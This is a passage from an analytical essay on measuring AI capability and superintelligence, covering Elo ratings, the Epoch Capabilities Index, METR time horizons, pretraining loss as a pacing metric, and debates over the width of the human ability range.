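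Each 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the odds by ten, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Elo ratings are therefore an interval scale, to the extent that real games follow the formula. The odds themselves form a ratio scale, since one player can have ten times another's odds. So for chess, "twice as far above the world champion as last year's program" has a definite meaning.

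However, a rating gap measures results, which depend on the contest as well as on the players. Suppose that games can't be drawn and that one player wins 64% of them, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. In best-of-nine matches, the same player would win 81% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points. The gap more than doubles even though neither player has improved. A game with more luck has the opposite effect and narrows the gap.

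The scale also stops working when one side always wins. A hundred wins in a row make a lead of less than about 600 points unlikely, but they don't show whether the lead is 1,000 or 10,000. To place a program far above every human, raters need a chain of weaker programs in between, each of which sometimes beats the next stronger one. If two players are so strong that every game between them is a draw, their ratings will be equal even if one understands the game much better.

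Outside games, there is often no opponent. Medical researchers are trying to cure diseases, and if we know only the odds that one will find a cure before another, we can't tell how many cures either will find.

### Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A test can take the place of the opponent. In an item response model, the standard tool behind many modern exams, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

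P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a is the question's slope. With a steep slope, a small difference in ability greatly changes the chance of success. With a slope of 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. This rises to 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Apart from the slope and the base of the exponent, this is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent.

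Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses the same S-shaped curve to combine AI models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, so it can compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other scores.

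The index's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. But Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If so, the index is an interval scale, as the second premise of the inference from human differences requires.

But the equal steps come from the formula. If we replace each ability θ with e^θ and each difficulty b with e^b, and rewrite the formula to match, every predicted benchmark score stays the same. A model that improves steadily by one unit a year on the old scale has its ability multiplied by about 2.7 every year on the new one. Both descriptions fit the benchmark results equally well, so we can't use the results to decide which is right.

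This may not matter much for comparing existing models. Epoch AI reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and a moderately different curve would probably still show progress speeding up. But the tests could explain part of the speedup. If newer benchmarks suit newer models especially well, scores will rise faster even if the models aren't improving any faster at everything else.

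Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

The main problem with using the ECI to measure a superintelligence is that, as Epoch AI notes, a wide range of ECI values fit almost equally well when scores are close to 100%. A mind that got full marks on every benchmark would have no definite score, since raising its estimated ability would always improve the fit slightly. The index has no maximum, but it can only measure minds that still fail some questions, so people have to write questions hard enough for them to fail. It also covers only AI models. The attempt to put people and models on one such index ran into difficulty because different questions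 are hard for each.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI ability in hours of human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

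In that paper, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

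Hours have a true zero, and two hours are twice as long as one, so the time horizon is a ratio scale of task length. If we treated it as a ratio scale of ability, each doubling would add as much ability as all earlier progress, and the 3.6 months before November 2026 would have brought as large an advance as the whole history of computing before them.

On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, those months were just one step of many. Epoch AI uses this scale when it looks for changes in the pace of progress, because it makes the trend roughly a straight line. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, about 5 points on it corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise on the index went with exponential growth in hours. Even after taking the logarithm, Epoch AI reports that the pace of progress in 2024 nearly doubled on the ECI but rose by only 40% on the time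 horizon.

Whether to use hours or their logarithm depends on the question. A manager who wants to know how long a job she can give a machine needs the hours, but hours have no clear advantage for measuring how much more able the machine has become.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A one-hour task for a maintainer could be a whole day's work for someone equally skilled who had never seen the code. A model's horizon would therefore be different if a different group of people were timed on the tasks.

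Long horizons don't always indicate intelligence, either. To multiply two million-digit numbers by the method taught in school, a person has to do a trillion small multiplications. At one a second, that takes more than 30,000 years. A laptop finishes in under a second, so its time horizon for multiplication is tens of thousands of years, but nobody thinks this makes it a superintelligence. METR avoids the problem by choosing tasks that call on many skills, but the horizon it measures then depends heavily on which tasks it chooses.

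METR can't measure ability above the human range by timing people, because no one can be timed on a task that no person can do. Timing people on tasks that take months is also very expensive. Capabilities already "are getting harder to measure", according to the title of the November 2026 update.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested a measure based on pretraining loss, which requires no human test-takers or hand-written questions. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers score each prediction by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The score is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The pretraining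 loss is the average of these scores, so lower is better. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same logarithmic rule for grading predictions.

Perplexity is the same measure in another form, e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Loss has a better claim to being a ratio scale than any other measure in this field. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, points out that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A model with half the loss can store the same text in half the space, so "twice as good" has an exact meaning when it refers to compressing that text.

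Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. To start, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

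Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Companies could also change the measured loss by changing how they train or evaluate a model. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

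Kaplan illustrated the first drawback by setting the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The Japanese news site oaoage lists the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
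| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 creates a harder problem, because its loss is better than o3's but it scores 12 points lower on the index. The difference in loss is 0.026, which was more than a year's progress at the pace before 2026. Taking the logarithm of hours gave a scale that roughly agreed with the ECI, but no such conversion can reconcile loss with the index, because they rank the two models in opposite orders. A limit on loss can work without equal steps as long as the order is right, since a model is either past the limit or not. The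 reversal shows that even the order can be wrong if we care about what the finished model can do.

How often this matters depends on how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) would have continued with pretraining loss held fixed. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same is true of the leading companies' closed models.

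OpenAI's record suggests that the share can be even higher for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Few users would have called them equally capable.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Two models might predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 180, but if one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13. Researchers can correct for this, but the companies also test on different text. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own code, so according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the levels.

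A company could also make its model's loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might go unnoticed. Larsen et al. still think a limit on perplexity would do good, though less than some other ways to slow AI development.

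Loss is also hard to use for measuring distance above humans because its lowest possible value is unknown. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as a new phone number in an email, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki listed this unknown floor among the proposal's difficulties. If the floor for OpenAI's test were 0.5, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have covered 7% of the remaining distance to it. If the floor were 0.85, the same step would have covered about half.

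The other defect is that people are bad at this task. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people predicted the next token worse than even fairly small language models. So by this measure machines had passed us before they could hold a useful conversation. We can't infer from the size of their lead in prediction how they compare with us in science or negotiation. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

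### The human range as a ruler

If no measure has a unit that works for every mind, we could use the distances between people as the unit. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, does this. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes artificial superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The project defines "much better" as ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the typical professional.

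This clearly improves on "greatly exceeds" because it specifies the size of the gap and applies task by task, so nobody has to measure intelligence in general. It resembles Chalmers's definition but uses a professional instead of a mouse, and we can compare a professional's work with that of the best person in the same field.

But it assumes that gaps below and above the best human can be measured in the same units, and performance on most tasks can be measured in several units. A programming job might take the typical professional ten hours and the best professional two.

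- In hours, the gap is eight. Twice that is sixteen, so the superintelligence would have to finish fourteen hours before it started.
- In jobs per hour, the typical professional does 0.1 and the best one 0.5, a gap of 0.4. The superintelligence would have to do 1.3 jobs an hour, which is one every 46 minutes.
- As a ratio, the best professional is five times as fast. Two more steps of that size make a factor of 25, so the superintelligence would have to finish in just under five minutes.

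All three calculations use the same two programmers and the same definition, but the first gives an impossible result and the third requires almost ten times the speed of the second. To apply the definition, someone has to choose a unit, and the programmers' behaviour doesn't determine which one.

The unit of measurement also grows with the number of people in a profession. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand professionals will on average be about 3.2 SDs above the typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. The bar for superintelligence would then be at 9.7 SDs in the small profession and 14.6 in the large one, even if the work were equally difficult. These numbers have the same problem as an IQ of 6,455, because no group of people could show what 14.6 SDs looks like.

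One way to avoid choosing a unit is to define a milestone by a decision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. DeepMind's comparison with thirty thousand experts working for ten years is a similar test with a far stronger rival. Both tests only require us to rank the system against its rival, not to measure the gap between them. We can set higher bars by adding experts or years, but those numbers don't give us a scale of intelligence, since thirty thousand experts are not ten times as intelligent as three thousand.

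## How wide the human range of ability is

The AI Futures Project takes the gap between typical professionals and the best ones as given, and measures a superintelligence's lead in multiples of it. People disagree about how large that gap is. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even the widest gap between people is tiny, and writers on AI have debated his argument ever since.

### The village idiot and Einstein

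Yudkowsky wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The last two almost touch, and the rest of the line is left for possible machines.

Yudkowsky put the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains are built alike. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few small genetic advantages, which Yudkowsky compared to "engine tweaks". The "brain-design-distance" between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater than that between the village idiot and Einstein.

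He also gave reasons to expect that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over how to divide the meat, so it is poorly suited to physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even though trillions of synapses are firing. And if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody comes close to that number.

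When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had been reading science fiction about planet-sized brains from the age of twelve. A simpler explanation is that the diagram's line has no unit. In the comments on the original Overcoming Bias blog post, Anna Salamon pointed out that the line could show how much design effort a mind requires or how much the mind can accomplish. People are obviously close together in design effort, because evolution took far longer to get from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans than to produce the differences between humans, but it is less obvious that they are close together in what they can accomplish.

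Yudkowsky granted the point but doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as his readers thought. He wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments, rather than accomplishments themselves, which also depend on circumstances. If we locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum and let the other write to physicists, they would accomplish very different things.

Bostrom took up the argument in his 2014 book. According to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the book cites Yudkowsky's writing on how thinking of AI in human terms can mislead people. Yudkowsky warned that AI might seem to jump sharply in intelligence only because people see the village idiot and Einstein as the ends of the scale "instead of nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general".

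### Two claims in one picture

The diagram illustrates two claims, that minds far above Einstein's are possible and that AI will move quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Scott Alexander spelled out the second claim in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, for all we know it could match the average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2.

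Even if the human range is a small part of the whole scale, machines could take a long time to cross it. If it covers 1% of the scale, a technology that advances by 0.02% of the scale a year needs fifty years to cross it, and one that advances by 1% a day needs a day. A quick crossing also wouldn't show that there is much room above the human range, because Einstein could be close to the limit.

How quickly AI moves from one level to the other depends on how much engineering work that takes. The similarity of human brains is evidence about the amount of work only if minds with similar brains take similar amounts of work to build.

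### How far apart people's results are

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected evidence against a narrow range in *The range of human intelligence*. It cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley compared the output of researchers who worked at the same laboratory. The most productive often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100.

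Researchers and Putnam entrants are far above average in their fields, so the range across the whole population must be wider. But tenfold output doesn't require tenfold ability. Suppose that finishing a paper takes five steps, such as choosing a problem and getting the experiment to work, and that output depends on the product of a researcher's skill at each. Someone who is 1.6 times as good at every step then produces about ten times as much. The number of zeros in the Putnam competition also depends on how hard the questions are. An easier exam would have spread out the scores of the bottom third and bunched up those at the top.

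AI Impacts also compares runners, whose bodies have nearly the same design. The fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast. These ratios are close to what the psychologist David Wechsler found in the 1930s for human capacities measured on scales with a true zero. The best person in a thousand often had only two or three times as much of the capacity as the worst.

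People differ by a factor of about two on some measures and ten on others. AI Impacts acknowledges that it's unclear how much of the larger differences comes from general ability rather than learning, motivation or narrower skills.

### How long machines took to cross the range

The history of AI is more direct evidence about engineering work. If the human range were narrow, machines should have gone from beginner to champion level quickly. AI Impacts first estimated that this took about forty years in chess and twenty-five in Go, and later revised both figures upwards.

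AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human level. It counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo points, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above any rating a human has held. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as the end point, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall. The 1957 rating is the weakest part of the estimate, since it comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

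The 1957 program was also the first that could play a complete game, so computers spent almost no time below the human range. Yudkowsky's diagram would suggest the reverse for chess. Progress also continued at about the same rate at the top of the range. Programs gained about 43 points a year from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from there to 3558 in 2020.

Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range in Go. They had passed human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. The early skill levels are informed guesses, because Go programs then rarely played in tournaments and had no ratings. Progress looks much faster over a shorter period. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later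 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

AI Impacts has made similar estimates for other tasks:

| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best player | 49 |
| Go | Beginner to the best player | More than 30 |
| Checkers (English draughts) | Beginner to above the best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
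| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

The figures for checkers and for StarCraft, a strategy video game, come from AI Impacts (2020), and the figure for eye disease comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The eye-disease programs started out performing just below the experts, so their ten years of progress covered only a small part of the human range.

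ImageNet is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which the player sees a photograph and may name five things it might show. AI Impacts had five untrained people try it, and their median error rate was 19%. The top of the human range was 5.1%, set by a researcher who had practised on a few hundred images. One AI system had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and another had 4.5% in 2015. Computers had taken at least fourteen years to reach the untrained level, so this task fits Yudkowsky's picture well.

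But nobody labels photographs for a living or competes at it, so the "trained" level was one person's score after a little practice. Millions of people play chess, and the best have trained since childhood. People also choose competitive games partly because practice makes so much difference in them. The human range is therefore probably narrower than games suggest and wider than ImageNet suggests.

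Data on the bottom of the human range are often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was originally meant to include more measurements of how long AI took to cross that range, but its aim changed, partly because researchers test some programs only against experts.

Years are also an imperfect measure of engineering work, because a few enthusiasts with slow computers can take decades to do what a large, well-funded industry does in three years. Even so, machines repeatedly took decades to get from beginner to champion level, which is strong evidence against machines crossing that range in days, at least for narrow programs that people improve by hand.

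General AI might cross the human range in fewer doublings of hardware than chess programs need. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, roughly estimated the effect of doubling a brain's size. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, and one standard deviation (SD) of brain size is about 10%. Doubling a brain's size would therefore add about seven SDs of size, which would correspond to about two SDs of intelligence and perhaps 300 Elo points in chess. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 points. The 2,000 points between beginner and champion would take about seven doublings at the rate estimated for brains, compared with 33 to 67 at the rate for chess programs.

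If AI gained as much from extra hardware as brains seem to gain from extra size, it could therefore cross the human range far faster than chess programs did. Grace calls each of the correlations in this calculation problematic. The calculation also assumes that brain size causes the difference in intelligence, and that the pattern holds for brains much larger than any person's.

### The argument from harmful mutations

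Brains that look almost the same can differ in ability as much as the village idiot's and Einstein's. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the inference that small changes to a design therefore bring large gains in intelligence, because the ablest people may just have a less damaged copy of the same design. The human range then doesn't imply that an AI at the village idiot's level is a few adjustments away from genius.

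She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because somebody has already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. An inventor whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest rocket car still has that work to do, so the similar speed doesn't mean the home-made car will soon be fast too.

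The biological version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Every child is born with some new mutations, and those that affect the brain usually do harm.
2. People with more of these mutations have slightly fewer surviving children on average, so natural selection gradually removes them.
3. The population settles at a balance where selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones appear.
4. At that balance, some people carry more harmful mutations than others, so people differ in intelligence.

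Suppose, using invented numbers, that each child receives on average one new mutation that harms the brain, and that selection removes 1% of the existing ones in every generation. The average person then carries 100 of them, because at that number selection removes one per generation, as many as arrive. In the standard model of this balance, the SD of the number people carry is the square root of the average, so it is 10. If every mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points, intelligence has an SD of 15 points, the same as on a real IQ scale.

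The calculation uses the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does. It doesn't use the difficulty of designing a better brain, so people would vary by the same amount whether a better design was one simple idea away or a thousand years of work. Variation among people is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to build something more intelligent.

The variation in human ability is weak evidence that brains are easy to improve, because harmful mutations alone might also produce it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would produce as much variation as we see. Then observing the variation could at most double the odds that brains are easy to improve, even if easily improved brains were certain to vary this much. If the chance is 80%, the odds rise by at most a quarter.

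Grace states the argument's main condition, which is that the harm from a typical mutation is not closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement. The argument also requires harmful mutations to be a major cause of the variation. If people differed mainly because some have recently evolved improvements that others lack, the differences would be some evidence of how easily improvements can be found.

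A reader suggested to Grace that computers might also be damaged copies of a good design, and that engineers could quickly repair them. She replied that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, so it would be strange to have a good design and only broken examples of it. This seems less strange now than in 2015, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is much more capable, largely because of further training.

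### Alexander's other explanations

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and AI Impacts' evidence convincing, so he looked for a way to reconcile them. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should be comparable to that between a mouse and an average person.

Alexander considered the possibility that people use very little of their brains' power on tasks like chess. He compared the brain to an expensive gaming computer on which a child is only allowed to play Minecraft. If the child needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it will be extremely slow however fast the computer is. Weak chess players might be relying on a similarly slow workaround, while strong players have found a way to use more of their brains' power. That would put the worst players near the bottom of what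 is possible, with a wide range above them. But Alexander objected that driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

Or machines might never be at a human level in any single skill. A self-driving car in 2017 had faster reflexes than any person but coped badly with ice, and its average across skills happened to fall within the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens, but he was surprised that the average of very high and very low scores would so often fall between the worst and best humans.

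His last explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong about accomplishment, because humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between humans are enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at 0 and gained 4 points a year would reach the chimpanzee's level in five years, but would need about 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

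Alexander thought this fitted the data best, though he found it hard to believe. It means that steady progress would take decades to cross the human range, which is reassuring. But it also means that evolution raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale once a basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

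### How much of the range is training

All the chess figures compare an untrained beginner with a champion who has practised for decades. A reader of Grace's post on the slow crossing objected that this mixes up general intelligence with training for one task. The best players might be only slightly more intelligent than the beginners but much better trained.

Matthew Barnett developed the objection in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). He distinguishes competence, what a person can do now, from learning ability, how fast the person acquires new skills. A blindfolded Magnus Carlsen would beat Barnett at chess, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett predicts that people with the same background knowledge and motivation will learn new tasks at roughly the same rate. He accepts that some people seem unable to learn calculus however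 hard they try, and he attributes this to a "broken part", much as Grace does.

*Two explanations* offers little evidence that learning rates are so similar, and everyday experience counts against the claim. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) gives a first-person account of being very bad at a skill that combines spatial reasoning with manual dexterity, and finding it extremely hard to improve. On this account, the low skill results from slow learning. This is one person's report, but most people could give a similar one.

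A better test would give people the same training from an early age. The Hungarian educator László Polgár came close to this when he taught his three daughters chess from early childhood. All three became very strong players, which shows that training can do a lot. None became as strong as Kasparov, so training probably doesn't explain all differences in ability. Because they were sisters, the experiment can't show how ordinary children would have done.

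If Barnett is right, the crossing times in chess and Go mainly measure how long programmers took to reproduce the effects of human practice. They would then be a poor guide to how fast AI improves in general learning ability, where the human range could still be narrow. In learning ability, machines were still far behind people even after they beat them at these games. Barnett estimates that AlphaGo played a hundred million games to reach the standard of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000.

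### Yudkowsky's revision

Language models provided a new test of the argument because they work across many domains without separate programming for each. One forum writer reasoned that if GPT-2 (2019) was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was above the village idiot, the diagram implied that a model as capable as Einstein would follow within about a year. No model that capable appeared in that time. These comparisons are guesses, but models clearly spent years at levels that people would recognise as human.

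In 2025 a user on X called the diagram "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later clarified that he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he hadn't thought anyone disputed that the space above Einstein was vast.

He also defended part of his record, saying that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject, apparently one with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

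Five years is short compared with 75, but this comparison overstates the support for the diagram, because AI was a small field for most of those years. If the effort going into AI had doubled every year, the last five years would account for 97% of the total. The crossing could therefore have taken most of the effort even though it took only five years.

Five years is also long compared with the timescale Yudkowsky predicted in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, where he expected the capability of advanced AI to rise suddenly over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". His prediction was about a later stage, in which an AI greatly outstrips everything around it, so the slow progress of language models up to 2025 doesn't refute it. But that progress removes one reason to believe the prediction, because it showed that the similarity of human brains was a bad guide to how quickly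 AI would improve.

### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Some people think language models are not a fair test of how wide the human range of intelligence is. They argue that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. A language model has read far more than any person, including many worked solutions to problems, so it can match an educated adult while being much less intelligent. Adding knowledge improves performance only slowly, so models would take years to cross the human range of performance even if the range of intelligence were narrow.

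The main evidence for this is how much data models need. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. By that definition, memorising a million solutions adds little to a model's intelligence.

Critics reply that developers have had little reason to make game-playing programs learn from few games, because a program can easily generate more games by playing itself. By one rough estimate, these programs are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than the human brain. Larger networks generally learn more from the same data, so the programs may need more games than people do because of their size and their developers' priorities, rather than because they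 lack something people have.

A deeper objection is that intelligence and knowledge may not be separable, because much of what we call intelligence in people could be learned methods for solving problems. That would help explain why training in one skill often does little for unrelated skills, and why some great scientists hold foolish opinions outside their own fields. If intelligence is mostly a large stock of such methods, a model that learns them also becomes intelligent.

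A related explanation is that models learn from internet text, which includes an enormous amount by ordinary people and very little by people like Einstein. Learning to imitate that text would quickly bring a model to an ordinary level, and progress would then become very slow. But the time horizons that METR measures were doubling about twice as fast by November 2026 as in early 2025, so developers apparently found ways to keep improving models after the easy gains from imitation.

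The dispute affects forecasts of how fast AI will cross the human range. If models have been substituting knowledge for intelligence, a future system that learns as efficiently as a person could still cross the range very quickly, and Yudkowsky's claim about speed would be right for that system. If models are not missing a separate ability, the years that language models have spent in the human range are the best available evidence, and they are evidence against his claim.

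### Room above the best people

These findings about variation and crossing times don't count against Yudkowsky's other claim, that minds much better than Einstein's are possible. AI Impacts said explicitly that it compared the human range with the space below it and did not try to estimate the space above.

How much room there is above the best humans depends on the task, and the best evidence comes from machines that have surpassed them. By 2020, chess programs were rated more than 600 points above the best human rating, and AI Impacts knew of no particular upper limit. In checkers, researchers computed in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a superintelligence can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

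## What higher ability does for people

The third premise of the inference from human differences is that being good at mental tasks has large effects, because among people more ability causes more achievement. If it had few effects, even a mind far better than Einstein's would achieve little. Researchers have tested whether ability causes achievement by giving mental tests to large groups, often of teenagers, and recording how their careers turned out. A career can't have caused a test score from twenty years earlier, but something else, such as well-educated parents, could have caused both.

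### Job performance

For decades, psychologists have compared workers' scores on ability tests with their job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter pooled these studies and estimated the correlation at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) listed a newer figure of 0.23.

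| Estimate | Correlation | Share of the variation in performance | Expected standing of a worker with an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | Better than 85% of workers |
| 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | Better than 73% |
| Newer figure | 0.23 | 5% | Better than 68% |

The last column assumes that workers overall have an average IQ of 100. On all three estimates, people with higher ability do better work, but on the newer ones a very bright worker is only moderately better than a typical one.

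The downward revision is mainly about range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ less in ability than the people the researchers want to know about. Suppose ability and performance correlate at 0.5 among all job applicants, and a company hires the half with the higher test scores. The people it hires are more alike in ability, with an SD about 0.6 times that of the applicants. Effort, luck and everything else that affects performance vary as much as before, so ability accounts for a smaller share of the differences in performance. The correlation falls to 0.33 among the people hired, and would fall to 0.23 if the company hired only the top tenth.

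An extra point of ability adds as much to performance among workers as it did among the applicants. The correlation is lower only because the workers differ less in ability. A weak correlation among professors or chief executives is therefore poor evidence that ability doesn't matter to their work.

Researchers can run this calculation backwards. If they find a correlation of 0.33 among workers and know that the company hired the top half of applicants by test score, they can infer a correlation of 0.5 among applicants. But if the company never used the test, its workers' scores may vary almost as much as the applicants' did. Then 0.33 is about right, and raising it to 0.5 overstates the correlation.

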